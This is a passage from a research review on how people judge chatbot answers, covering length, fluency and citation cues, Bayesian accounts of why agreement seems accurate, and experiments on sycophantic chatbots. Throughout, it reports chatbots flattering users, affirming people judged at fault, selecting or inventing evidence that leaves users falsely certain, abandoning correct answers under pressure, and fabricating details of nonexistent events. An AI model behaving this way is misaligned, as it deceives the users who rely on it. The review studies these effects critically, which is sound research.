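The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. Another version, typically nine words, had no explanation and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none.

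Longer explanations made readers more willing to accept answers as correct but did not help them find the errors. Their average discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. The model had chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate.

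Length is more useful when a good answer needs several pieces of information. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and found that AI answers to patients were generally longer and more detailed than doctors' answers. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, for example, AI answers averaged 211 words and doctors' answers averaged 52. Raters often judged the AI answers more complete, and they may well have been right, since it is hard to cover possible causes, warning signs and next steps in 52 words.

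A more complete answer is better information, but it is not necessarily more accurate. In one of the reviewed studies, Yan and colleagues compared ChatGPT with specialists on questions about inflammatory bowel disease. ChatGPT scored higher on completeness, but its accuracy scores were no different from the specialists'.

In another study in the review, Armbruster and colleagues found that patients rated ChatGPT's answers as more useful than those of medical experts. Physicians also rated ChatGPT's answers as more correct (4.51 out of 5, compared with 3.55), so the patients' preference was reasonable. But the patients could not tell which answers physicians considered potentially harmful, and they rated even the flawed ones highly. The answers in these studies differed in several ways besides length. The AI answers were usually warmer, for example, and Richter and colleagues found no randomised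 trials to include.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where users asked questions and two unnamed chatbots with web search answered side by side. In seven weeks, users cast more than 12,000 votes for the answers they preferred. Longer answers tended to win, but the association was less than half as strong for simple factual questions as for all questions together.

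On other kinds of question too, Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length only until the answers became repetitive.

A long answer deserves credit for completeness if it covers each part of a question that has several. Elaborating on one claim is no reason to judge the answer more accurate, and each further claim could be wrong.

### Fluency

Fluent writing is grammatical, smooth and easy to follow. Nearly all chatbot answers are fluent, so fluency cannot help readers separate correct answers from incorrect ones, although it might make all of them more believable. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found problems with grammar or spelling in only about 1% of answers, too few to show how such problems affect ratings. Fluency might be a reasonable cue when judging human writers, because careless grammar may well go with careless facts.

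The experiment also compared complex and simple language by asking the model either to use long words and technical terms or to write as if for a child. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones, not a significant difference, but they tended to rate the complex answers higher for overall quality. Technical vocabulary may therefore make an answer seem better without making people less likely to report errors in it.

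In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) examined how readers miss errors in chatbot answers. Three academics from the research team evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They often confused one criterion with another, such as correctness with depth, and their scores seemed to follow an overall impression. Fluent, well-structured answers could receive positive scores even when they were contradictory or out of date.

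One question in the third round was about a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education" that does not exist. Gemini correctly pointed this out but still listed changes, based on other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators reported the problem. This shows that researchers who knew they were looking for errors could still miss them in a well-written answer. The study cannot show how much fluency contributed, because it had so few evaluators and did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same answer.

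### Citations

A citation seems like a better cue than style, because it offers the reader a way to check the claim. In *Search Arena*, answers with more citations won more votes. Miroyan and colleagues estimated the association with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of contests between pairs:

log-odds that answer A beats answer B = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + β × (difference in the feature)

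A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tend to win. The number of citations had a β of 0.21. The researchers then used a language model to compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the web page cited for it. Users apparently rewarded irrelevant citations (β = 0.27) about as much as citations that supported their claims (β = 0.29). The number of citations that contradicted their claims had no significant association with votes.

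The analysis is correlational, so it does not prove that irrelevant citations caused people to believe the answers. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. The votes also record preference rather than perceived accuracy, and a user might appreciate a link as further reading even if it does not support the sentence before it.

Citations can be a sign that a chatbot has looked something up, which often improves its answer. A test on a general chatbot site compared versions of Gemini with and without web search, with the citations hidden. Users had no significant preference overall, but they preferred the version with search for factual questions. Searching therefore seems to improve factual answers in ways people value even when they can't see the sources.

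The number of citations is a poorer guide. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally did well in *Search Arena*, although they cited fewer sources than similar models without this step. Records of their reasoning show that they filtered out irrelevant sources, so a shorter list can result from more careful selection.

Oliveira and colleagues found that their evaluators had no consistent way of checking sources. The evaluators tended to see answers with more references as more credible, and some answers scored well despite unreliable sources or broken links. They also marked down some correct answers that had credible sources.

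Superficial checking can also fail when the sources are good. When asked about an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels that never took place, Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible sources on the topics such a summit might have covered. A reader who checked only that the links worked and led to reputable organisations would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, they would have had to read the cited pages and notice that they didn't mention the summit.

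### Keeping the cues constant when testing agreement

These effects complicate experiments on agreement. In the example about Nice, the agreeing reply can be only a few words long, while the correcting reply has to include an explanation of the mistake, which makes it longer and more detailed. Readers who rate the two replies equally might still favor agreement, because the extra detail could raise the correcting reply's rating enough to hide that preference.

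The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If a chatbot corrects the user tentatively ("I could be mistaken, but isn't the capital Paris?"), readers might rate the reply lower because it sounds unsure. A researcher who compared only the average ratings would then wrongly conclude that readers disliked the disagreement.

Telling a model to change one feature of its answers often changes others. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers excluded refusals from their main comparison, but the remaining cautious answers still tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual claims that could be wrong.

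Steyvers and colleagues describe a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 first answered, correctly, that the carts have the same velocity after the collision. When it was told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a doubtful-sounding reason and then switched to a wrong answer. Telling a chatbot to agree or disagree could similarly change the facts in its reply as well as the side it takes.

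The safest design uses pairs of replies that take different sides but match in length, certainty, style and sources. Separate readers can then check that the replies match. Matching them is hard because cues overlap. Hosking and colleagues, for example, found that answers in simple language also seemed less assertive. Researchers can instead measure the cues and adjust for them statistically, but that works only for the cues they measure.

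The experiment also needs to include some users who are right, so that agreeing replies are sometimes correct and disagreeing ones sometimes wrong. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell from the ratings whether people responded to the agreement or to the error.

If agreeable chatbots also tend to sound more certain, matching answers for confidence removes part of what people experience when they use one. An unmatched comparison can be a better guide to how people will rate a particular chatbot in everyday use, though researchers can't attribute the whole difference to agreement.

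## Why agreement can be taken for accuracy

Readers might rate a reply that agrees with them as more accurate than one that disagrees, even if the two replies match in length, certainty and style. They may be making a reasonable inference: if a claim is probably true, a reply that confirms it is probably right. They may be looking for faults mainly in the reply they did not want to read. Or they may enjoy the agreement and therefore judge the chatbot to be more competent. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

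### Agreement as evidence about the source

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, modelled how news consumers can reasonably treat agreement as a sign of quality. The consumers in the model do not know how good a news outlet is, so they judge it using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. When a report matches what they already expected, they conclude that the outlet is probably good. Outlets can therefore gain a reputation for quality by slanting reports towards their customers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone in the market worse off.

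The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a user is 80% sure of a claim and asks a source whether it is true. The source is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. An expert agrees with the user either by being right about a true claim or by being wrong about a false one:

P(agree | expert) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

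A guesser agrees half the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a source that agrees is an expert:

P(expert | agree) = (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.60

One agreeing reply raises the user's estimate of the probability that the source is an expert from 50% to about 60%, and one disagreeing reply lowers it to about 34%. The user makes this judgment without looking anything up, by comparing the reply with their own belief, which may be wrong. The surer they are of that belief, the more the source's answer affects their opinion of it.

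| User's confidence in the claim | Source is an expert, if it agrees | Source is an expert, if it disagrees | Agreeing reply is correct | Disagreeing reply is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 34% | 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 63% | 22% | 98% | 11% |

The last two columns show the perceived accuracy that a perfectly rational user would report. At 80% confidence, this user gives the agreeing reply a 90% chance of being correct and the disagreeing reply only 37%. Rating agreeing replies as more accurate is therefore not, on its own, evidence of bad reasoning. The ratings can still be badly wrong, because they depend on what the user already believes, which may be false. Someone who is 95% sure that Nice is the capital of France would give the reply about Paris an 11% chance of being correct.

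### A source that always agrees

The calculation assumes that the source forms its answer without regard to the user's opinion. Now add a third type of source, as likely as the other two, that always agrees. Each type starts at one in three, and after an agreeing reply the probabilities are:

- expert: 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50 + 1.00) ≈ 33%
- guesser: 0.50 / 2.24 ≈ 22%
- always agrees: 1.00 / 2.24 ≈ 45%

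If the source agrees, the probability that it is an expert stays about the same, and "always agrees" becomes the most likely type. If it disagrees, the probability that it is an expert is now about 34%, slightly higher than if it agrees, because disagreement rules out the source that always agrees.

The difference grows with repeated agreement. Suppose the source agrees with the user on five separate claims, and the user is 80% sure of each. A user who has considered only experts and guessers will be about 88% sure that the source is an expert. A user who has also considered sources that always agree will be 18% sure that it is an expert and 80% sure that it always agrees.

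A source that always agrees is as accurate as the user. If the user is right about 80% of such claims, so is the source, and it will look much better than a guesser to anyone who checks its record. But its agreement adds no information, because it would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true. A user who knew this would still be 80% confident after hearing it agree. A user who assumed it was either an expert or a guesser would become 90% confident. That user would be mistaking a reply shaped by their own view for independent confirmation, and would do so on false claims as well as true ones.

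In *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, which presents no new data, Du (2025) suggests that users may treat a chatbot's answers as corroborating evidence when it is only producing text that fits the conversation so far. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues similarly that examples selected to fit a user's hypothesis can mislead even a rational user who mistakes them for a fair sample.

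People also have trouble judging whether opinions are independent in other settings. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people trusted a consensus even when the opinions behind it were redundant, and discounted independent opinions that conflicted. Experts can have this problem too. Another study in the review found that when an AI recommendation matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour, it reinforced the mistake, an effect the researchers called "false confirmation".

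*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides some evidence from chatbot users. On subjective tasks, talking to a baseline chatbot raised participants' certainty by about 0.13 standard deviations, and talking to a more sycophantic one raised it by 0.20, a significantly larger increase. If the sycophantic chatbot's replies depended more on what participants already thought, participants who properly allowed for this should have gained less certainty from it than from the baseline one. On objective tasks the increases were 0.16 and 0.17, which did not differ significantly. The result for subjective tasks is harder to call a mistake, though, because people can become more certain of a preference without being wrong about a fact.

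### Closer scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

People may also examine evidence more critically when they dislike its conclusion. In a classic experiment, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 undergraduates, some for capital punishment and some against it, two supposed studies of the subject with opposite results. They expected the students to accept the study that supported their view at face value and criticise the other, and both groups did find the supporting study more convincing. The same mixed evidence could therefore make the two groups disagree more.

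The finding that people rate evidence more highly when it supports their views has held up better than the finding that mixed evidence makes those views more extreme. Across four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people assessed essays on two controversial issues. But a later article, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that people rarely moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one after seeing mixed evidence. People can therefore give an unwelcome study a lower rating without becoming surer of their own view.

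In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), participants spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. The same could easily happen with chatbot replies. A reader might check every step of a reply that contradicts them, skim one that agrees with them, and then rate the second more highly because they noticed no faults in it.

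Scientists also judge research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agree with their beliefs. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found this first among advanced graduate students in the sciences and then among practising scientists on opposite sides of a dispute.

A blog post on the research, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), explains that Koehler wrote to people on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. He contacted 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. Each received a description of an invented telepathy experiment. The method was either good or bad, for example in how it randomised trials and separated the sender from the receiver, and most versions also gave a positive or negative result. Both groups rated experiments more highly when the results agreed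 with their views. This effect was stronger among the sceptics, although the difference was only marginally significant. In respondents' written comments, experiments with good methods did not receive significantly fewer criticisms than those with bad methods.

Much of this could be the same reasonable inference rather than bias. If telepathy is almost certainly impossible, a positive result probably comes from a flaw that the report doesn't mention, so a sceptic has good reason to rate the experiment lower. Checking an unwelcome reply more carefully can also be a sensible use of time. In the example above, the disagreeing reply had a 63% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for the agreeing one.

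Druckman and McGrath (2018) raise this difficulty about climate change. Many researchers think that American Republicans and Democrats disagree about its causes because they reject information that contradicts their beliefs. Druckman and McGrath argue that the two groups might instead differ on which information is credible, and that the evidence does not clearly favour the first explanation. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) describes it as well established that people judge expert knowledge, and the experts who promote it, by whether these fit their own policy views, but that pattern is also compatible with either explanation.

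Scrutiny is most clearly biased when it depends on something other than how probable the claim is. According to *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, emotional conviction changes the size and form of the bias. If two people are equally sure of a claim but only one is upset to see it challenged, then under Bayes' rule, they have no reason to rate the challenge differently. But emotional conviction and confidence often go together, so an experiment would have to measure both to separate their effects.

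### Liking a source that agrees

The explanation based on liking comes from research on friendship and attraction. People tend to like others who share their attitudes, values and personality, which psychologists call the similarity-attraction effect. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) note in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* that perceived similarity increases feelings of mutual understanding and validation. If those feelings affect how people judge a chatbot overall, one that shares their opinion will seem more competent as well as more pleasant.

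In one experiment, participants rated a chatbot as more competent if it shared their opinion, but not if it shared their personality. This is hard to explain if any similarity makes a chatbot seem competent. It fits better with the idea that people reasonably infer competence from agreement, because sharing someone's opinion suggests being right about it, while being equally talkative does not. But people may also find shared opinions more pleasant than shared personality, so the result does not rule out that they rated the chatbot as more competent because they liked it more.

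Ratings of quality and enjoyment often rise together. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading a report of it. Participants who predicted correctly rated the study's method more favourably and found its results more interesting and important. The pleasure of having been right may have raised their opinion of the method, or they may have found the results more interesting because they thought the study was sound.

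### How to separate the explanations

Three comparisons would help to tell the explanations apart.

| | Reasonable inference | Biased scrutiny | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment and perceived accuracy | Agreement raises perceived accuracy, even if nobody enjoys it more | Readers find more faults in disagreeing replies | Enjoyment rises too, and praise alone can raise perceived accuracy |
| The user has no leaning on the claim | No effect of the side taken | Little or no effect | No view to agree with, but praise still works |
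| The user learns that the chatbot adapts to them | Agreement loses most of its value as evidence | Disagreement still attracts more scrutiny | The effect lasts as long as agreement is pleasant |

Researchers could also measure how well people tell correct replies from incorrect ones, separately for replies that agree with them and replies that disagree. If people check disagreeing replies more carefully, they should judge those more accurately. This assumes they are looking for the truth, because someone determined to refute a reply may reject it even when it is correct.

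Reading time and changes in confidence are weaker evidence than they seem. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence. They then heard a scripted AI recommendation that confirmed or contradicted their choice, and decided again. Participants took longer to decide when the AI contradicted them. Their confidence rose after confirmation but barely changed after contradiction.

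A perfectly rational user could produce this pattern, even though it looks like biased scrutiny, in which people welcome support and brush off criticism. Participants often acted on criticism, changing their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which the AI contradicted them, compared with 1.2% when it confirmed them. People who are considering a change of mind need more time, and their final confidence rating may refer to a different diagnosis. In the earlier example with only experts and guessers, a user who starts 60% sure of a claim becomes 78% sure after an agreeing reply. After a disagreeing reply, they become 61% sure of the opposite claim, so their confidence hardly moves although they have changed their mind. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not score any diagnosis as correct, so their experiment cannot show whether participants were right to switch.

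Telling users that the chatbot adapts to them is a more promising test, but it would not make even a perfect reasoner immune to the chatbot's agreement. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasons by Bayes' rule. The user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user voices an opinion and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. In a certain share of rounds the chatbot is sycophantic and chooses or invents the evidence that best supports the opinion just voiced. In the other rounds it reports a randomly chosen true fact.

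Honest evidence in this simulation is weak and points to the truth three times in five. A naive user, who thinks every reply is honest, multiplies the odds of whichever side a reply supports by 1.5. If one side gets twelve more replies than the other, this user's confidence in it rises from 50% to over 99%. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the naive users became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

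Chandra and colleagues then simulated informed users, who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate from its replies how often it is. These users were misled much less often. When the chatbot was very sycophantic, they usually noticed, discounted its replies and stayed undecided. But when it was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds, they still became sure of the false claim significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Informed users also did worse when the chatbot could only choose which true facts to present than when it could invent evidence, probably because selected facts are harder to tell from honest replies. If real people still put some trust in agreement after a warning, they could therefore be responding reasonably to uncertainty about how far the chatbot adapts to them.

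Real users vary more than simulated ones. In the user studies that Chandra and colleagues review, some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, as they would if they were making a reasonable inference. Others accepted the sycophancy as valid or even desirable, which is easier to explain by their liking for agreement. But people can also enjoy agreement they no longer believe.

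## Ratings of chatbots that agree with opinions and conduct

People also ask chatbots whether they owe a friend an apology, or discuss gun control with them. Researchers cannot look up the correct answers to such questions, so they cannot compare people's ratings with correctness. Several large experiments have found, however, that people rate a chatbot more highly when it takes their side. It is harder to tell whether they raise their ratings when it agrees or lower them when it disagrees.

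### Approval of the user's conduct

Cheng and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on whether the poster behaved badly. They chose only posts where the vote had gone against the poster. Eleven leading language models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes adapted from the forum, without knowing how the vote had gone, and read a reply that either affirmed the person's actions or disapproved of them, as the voters had. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot over eight rounds of live chat. The affirming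 chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

The table shows how much higher participants rated the affirming replies, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Advantage of affirming replies | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Performance trust (capability) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
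| Moral trust (integrity) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Would return with similar questions | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Quality ratings were about 9% to 15% higher for affirming replies. Performance trust was 6% to 8% higher in the style experiment and the live chats, the two for which Cheng and colleagues report percentages.

In the live chats, participants rated the affirming chatbot 0.46 points higher for quality than the disapproving one. That is a difference of roughly 9%, which implies that the disapproving chatbot averaged about 5 out of 7. Participants apparently thought that both chatbots gave good answers and that the affirming one gave better ones.

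Affirmation also made less difference in the live chats than in the imagined disputes, even though participants were discussing their own conduct. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues say they steered participants towards ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. A chatbot has less to approve or condemn in a minor quarrel where both people have a point.

Friendly wording probably does not explain the higher quality ratings. In the style experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote a warm, human-like version and a neutral, machine-like version of each reply. Style had no significant effect on quality ratings, and affirmation raised them by a similar amount in both styles. The one exception among the ratings was moral trust, which affirmation affected less when the reply was warm.

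In the other experiment with imagined disputes, AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it and told the others that AI had. Participants rated replies labelled as human 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for moral trust, but replies labelled as AI influenced participants just as much.

Participants who received affirming replies judged themselves more "in the right", by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received disapproving replies.

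This makes the quality ratings harder to interpret, because participants rated the advice only after it could have changed their opinion. If a reply convinced someone that they had behaved well, they had good reason to think it was accurate, so their rating is not an independent check on its accuracy. The same is true if a disapproving reply convinced someone that they had behaved badly.

Participants often described the affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the chatbots had only echoed the user's view. Affirmation had a stronger influence on participants who considered the adviser more objective. Apparent objectivity may make advice more persuasive, but people may also call advice objective once it has persuaded them.

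The affirming replies to the imagined disputes were worse if judged by the Reddit forum's verdict, which they contradicted, but reasonable people can disagree with that verdict. In the live chats, the researchers had only the participant's account of the conflict, so nobody could tell which chatbot had judged it correctly. The experiments show that people rate affirming advice as better, but not that they rate incorrect advice as more accurate.

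### What a neutral reply would show

Every participant received either approval or disapproval. The difference between the two groups therefore combines two possible effects:

agreeing − disagreeing = (agreeing − neutral) + (neutral − disagreeing)

The reward for agreement is how much higher people rate affirming replies than neutral ones, and the penalty for disagreement is how much lower they rate disapproving replies than neutral ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that affirming replies average 5.6 for quality and disapproving ones 5.1. If neutral replies also averaged 5.1, people would only be rewarding agreement. If neutral replies averaged 5.6, people would only be penalising disagreement, and a chatbot that took no side would be rated as highly as one that took the user's side. If the neutral average fell in between, people would be doing both.

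Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They found that people often interpreted "neutral" replies as affirming. In the earlier version of the paper, they suggest that this happens because, when a user says what they think and asks what to do next, a chatbot that offers practical suggestions without questioning the user's account seems to accept it.

Using a baseline chatbot for comparison, one without instructions to be more or less agreeable, does not solve the problem, because baseline chatbots are already moderately agreeable. They affirmed about half of the people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

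Disapproval of someone's conduct may also be an unusually unpleasant kind of disagreement. Telling a user they treated their sister badly is a criticism of them, while telling them Nice is not the capital of France only corrects a fact. Any drop in ratings in these experiments could be a reaction to the criticism, and might be smaller for a factual correction.

### Political and social opinions

Disagreement about politics need not involve any criticism of the user. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 participants hold short conversations with chatbots about divisive political issues. A news article by Hedrih (2026), *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the three experiments:

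- In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm the participant's view, told it to question that view and introduce other perspectives, or gave it no instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.
- The second, with 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.
- The third, with 1,183 participants, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It dropped the chatbot without instructions and divided both the agreeing and the disagreeing chatbots into versions that gave facts and versions that did not.

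Participants preferred the agreeing chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeing ones highly biased. Bias is one of the few things participants judged in these experiments that researchers can check, because they set it themselves. They told the agreeing chatbot to support whatever the participant believed, so it was heavily slanted, but participants did not recognise this. The disagreeing chatbot was slanted too, although its instructions to introduce other perspectives may have made it the more balanced of the two.

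In the experiment that compared chatbots with and without facts, participants' attitudes became more extreme mainly because the agreeing chatbots gave them one-sided facts, while their enjoyment depended on validation. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeing one when both gave facts, but that there was no difference when neither did. A chatbot that selects facts to suit the user could therefore influence opinions without being especially enjoyable, and satisfaction ratings would not reveal the problem.

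Attitudes changed only slightly. In the 2025 version of the paper that Iyer summarises, the agreeing chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had expected it to act like the agreeing chatbot.

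A penalty for disagreement explains the bias ratings better than a reward for agreement does. People should also see a balanced chatbot as unbiased, so a chatbot that agrees with them has little room to score better. But Rathje and colleagues report a preference for agreeing chatbots over disagreeing ones, which either effect could produce. The conversations about pets cannot provide a midpoint between the two, because a chatbot that discusses cats takes no political side.

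Another weakness of these comparisons is that agreeing and disagreeing chatbots write different things, and one might argue better than the other. Eder and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the chatbot a position regardless of the participant's opinion, so a chatbot with the same instructions agreed with some people and disagreed with others.

The researchers recruited 1,000 people to represent the British population. Each participant rated their agreement with four statements on one of five topics, such as whether the rich should pay higher taxes or whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment. Participants then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with GPT-5, which the researchers had told to argue for or against the proposition and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales.

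| Rating of the chatbot | Correlation with the participant's support for the proposition, chatbot in favour | The same correlation, chatbot against | Effect of shared opinion | Effect of shared personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.23 | −0.20 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Trust | 0.29 | −0.24 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Satisfaction | 0.22 | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.05 |

Participants who supported the proposition more strongly rated the chatbot that argued for it as more competent and the one that argued against it as less competent. Better arguments on one side cannot explain this pattern, because people on each side gave higher ratings to the chatbot that agreed with them.

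The last two columns give effects in standard deviations. When a chatbot's position was one standard deviation closer to the participant's, its competence rating was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. This effect is reliable but not large. The correlations mean that participants' opinions accounted for only about 2% to 8% of the variation in ratings of competence and trustworthiness.

Shared personality brought no such advantage. Introverts rated the introverted chatbot as less competent and less trustworthy than extroverts did, while both groups rated the extroverted one about equally. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved chatbot. They tested only introversion and extroversion, so matching users on another trait, such as conscientiousness, might have a different effect.

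Participants also found a chatbot warmer when it shared their opinion, although its instructions did not tell it to be friendlier to people it agreed with. A high warmth rating may therefore reflect agreement as well as manner. Researchers who adjust for perceived warmth to isolate the effect of agreement could thus remove part of that effect.

People rated the chatbot that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that did not. The comparison is slightly unfair, because people who already agree with a chatbot have less room to move towards its view. Part of the change may also be a statistical artefact. People who give an unusually strong answer the first time tend to give a more moderate one the second time, which looks like movement towards a chatbot that disagrees with them. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat ratings of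 persuasiveness as measurements of it.

This experiment also had no neutral condition, because the chatbot always took a side. The 124 participants whose answers put them exactly in the middle are a partial substitute. If they rated the chatbot as highly as people who agreed with it did, that would suggest that disagreement lowers ratings. If they rated it as low as people who disagreed with it did, that would suggest that agreement raises them. Eder and colleagues fitted straight lines to the ratings, which cannot show which is true because a straight line treats the two effects as equal. People without an opinion may also differ from people who have one in other ways, such as caring less about the topic.

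### Chatbots that are more agreeable than usual

If people reward agreement, making an ordinary chatbot more agreeable should raise its ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions. The accuracy-first version, which they call "objective", was told to judge claims on their merits and to change its position only if the user gave it a good reason. The mildly sycophantic version was told to affirm the user before gently raising any concerns, and the strongly sycophantic version was told never to say the user was wrong.

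Naveed and Fain first ran standard tests on all four versions, without any participants.

| Result of the test | Accuracy-first | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Cleared both sides of blame for the same conflict | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Gave the correct answer after pressure to change it | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |

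In the test of accuracy under pressure, the chatbot answered a question, and a simulated user then argued repeatedly for a different answer. Without pressure, the versions scored about the same on general knowledge questions (53% to 54%), so the differences under pressure came from how easily they changed their answers.

In the opinion study, 200 Americans each used one of the versions to discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each conversation they rated several statements from 1 to 5. One of these, "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM", measures perceived accuracy more closely than a general question about trust in the chatbot would.

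The accuracy-first version averaged 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. After adjusting for topic and for participants' initial opinions, confidence and familiarity with the topic, Naveed and Fain estimated the gap at 0.52 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.78. The accuracy-first version also scored about 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than each of the other versions for satisfaction and for treating the participant's viewpoint respectfully.

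The sycophantic versions, which were more flattering and deferential, did not significantly outscore the baseline on any of these ratings. The strongly sycophantic version scored 0.03 points above the baseline for respect and 0.12 points below it for satisfaction, judging by the adjusted figures. The study had about 50 participants per version, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The baseline's satisfaction score was also 4.41 out of 5, which left little room to improve.

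Ratings fell when the chatbot became more independent and did not rise when it became more agreeable. This suggests a penalty for disagreement, although the baseline already tended to agree with users. In tests where a chatbot chose between two answers, one of which matched the user's stated view, the baseline agreed with the user in 72% to 80% of cases, compared with about half for a chatbot that ignored the user's view. On one of these tests, a survey of opinions about language research, the accuracy-first version agreed in 55% of cases, the baseline in 72% and the strongly sycophantic version in 90%.

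By that measure, the accuracy-first version was the closest to neutral. The gap in trust could then mean that people trust a chatbot more when it agrees as much as they are used to, but that further agreement adds no trust. The tests do not show whether this is true, because the accuracy-first version also had instructions to push back directly and point out flaws without being asked, and participants discussing the four-day week may well have found it critical.

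The instructions also changed much more than whether the chatbot agreed. The accuracy-first version was told to skip unnecessary praise, keep its replies short and admit uncertainty, while both sycophantic versions were told to be warm and reassuring. Longer and more confident answers often get higher ratings, so the accuracy-first version had several disadvantages unrelated to the side it took. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of agreement from the effect of how the chatbot expressed it.

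The study measured accuracy with factual questions and simulated users, but it took trust ratings from conversations about policy, so it doesn't show anyone preferring a wrong answer to a correct one. A conversation about whether governments should ban plastic straws gives a chatbot little chance to show that it will keep a correct answer when a user disagrees. The "accuracy-approval gap" in the title is therefore a difference between results on two separate tests. People might trust the accuracy-first version more if they saw the baseline give in on a fact they could check.

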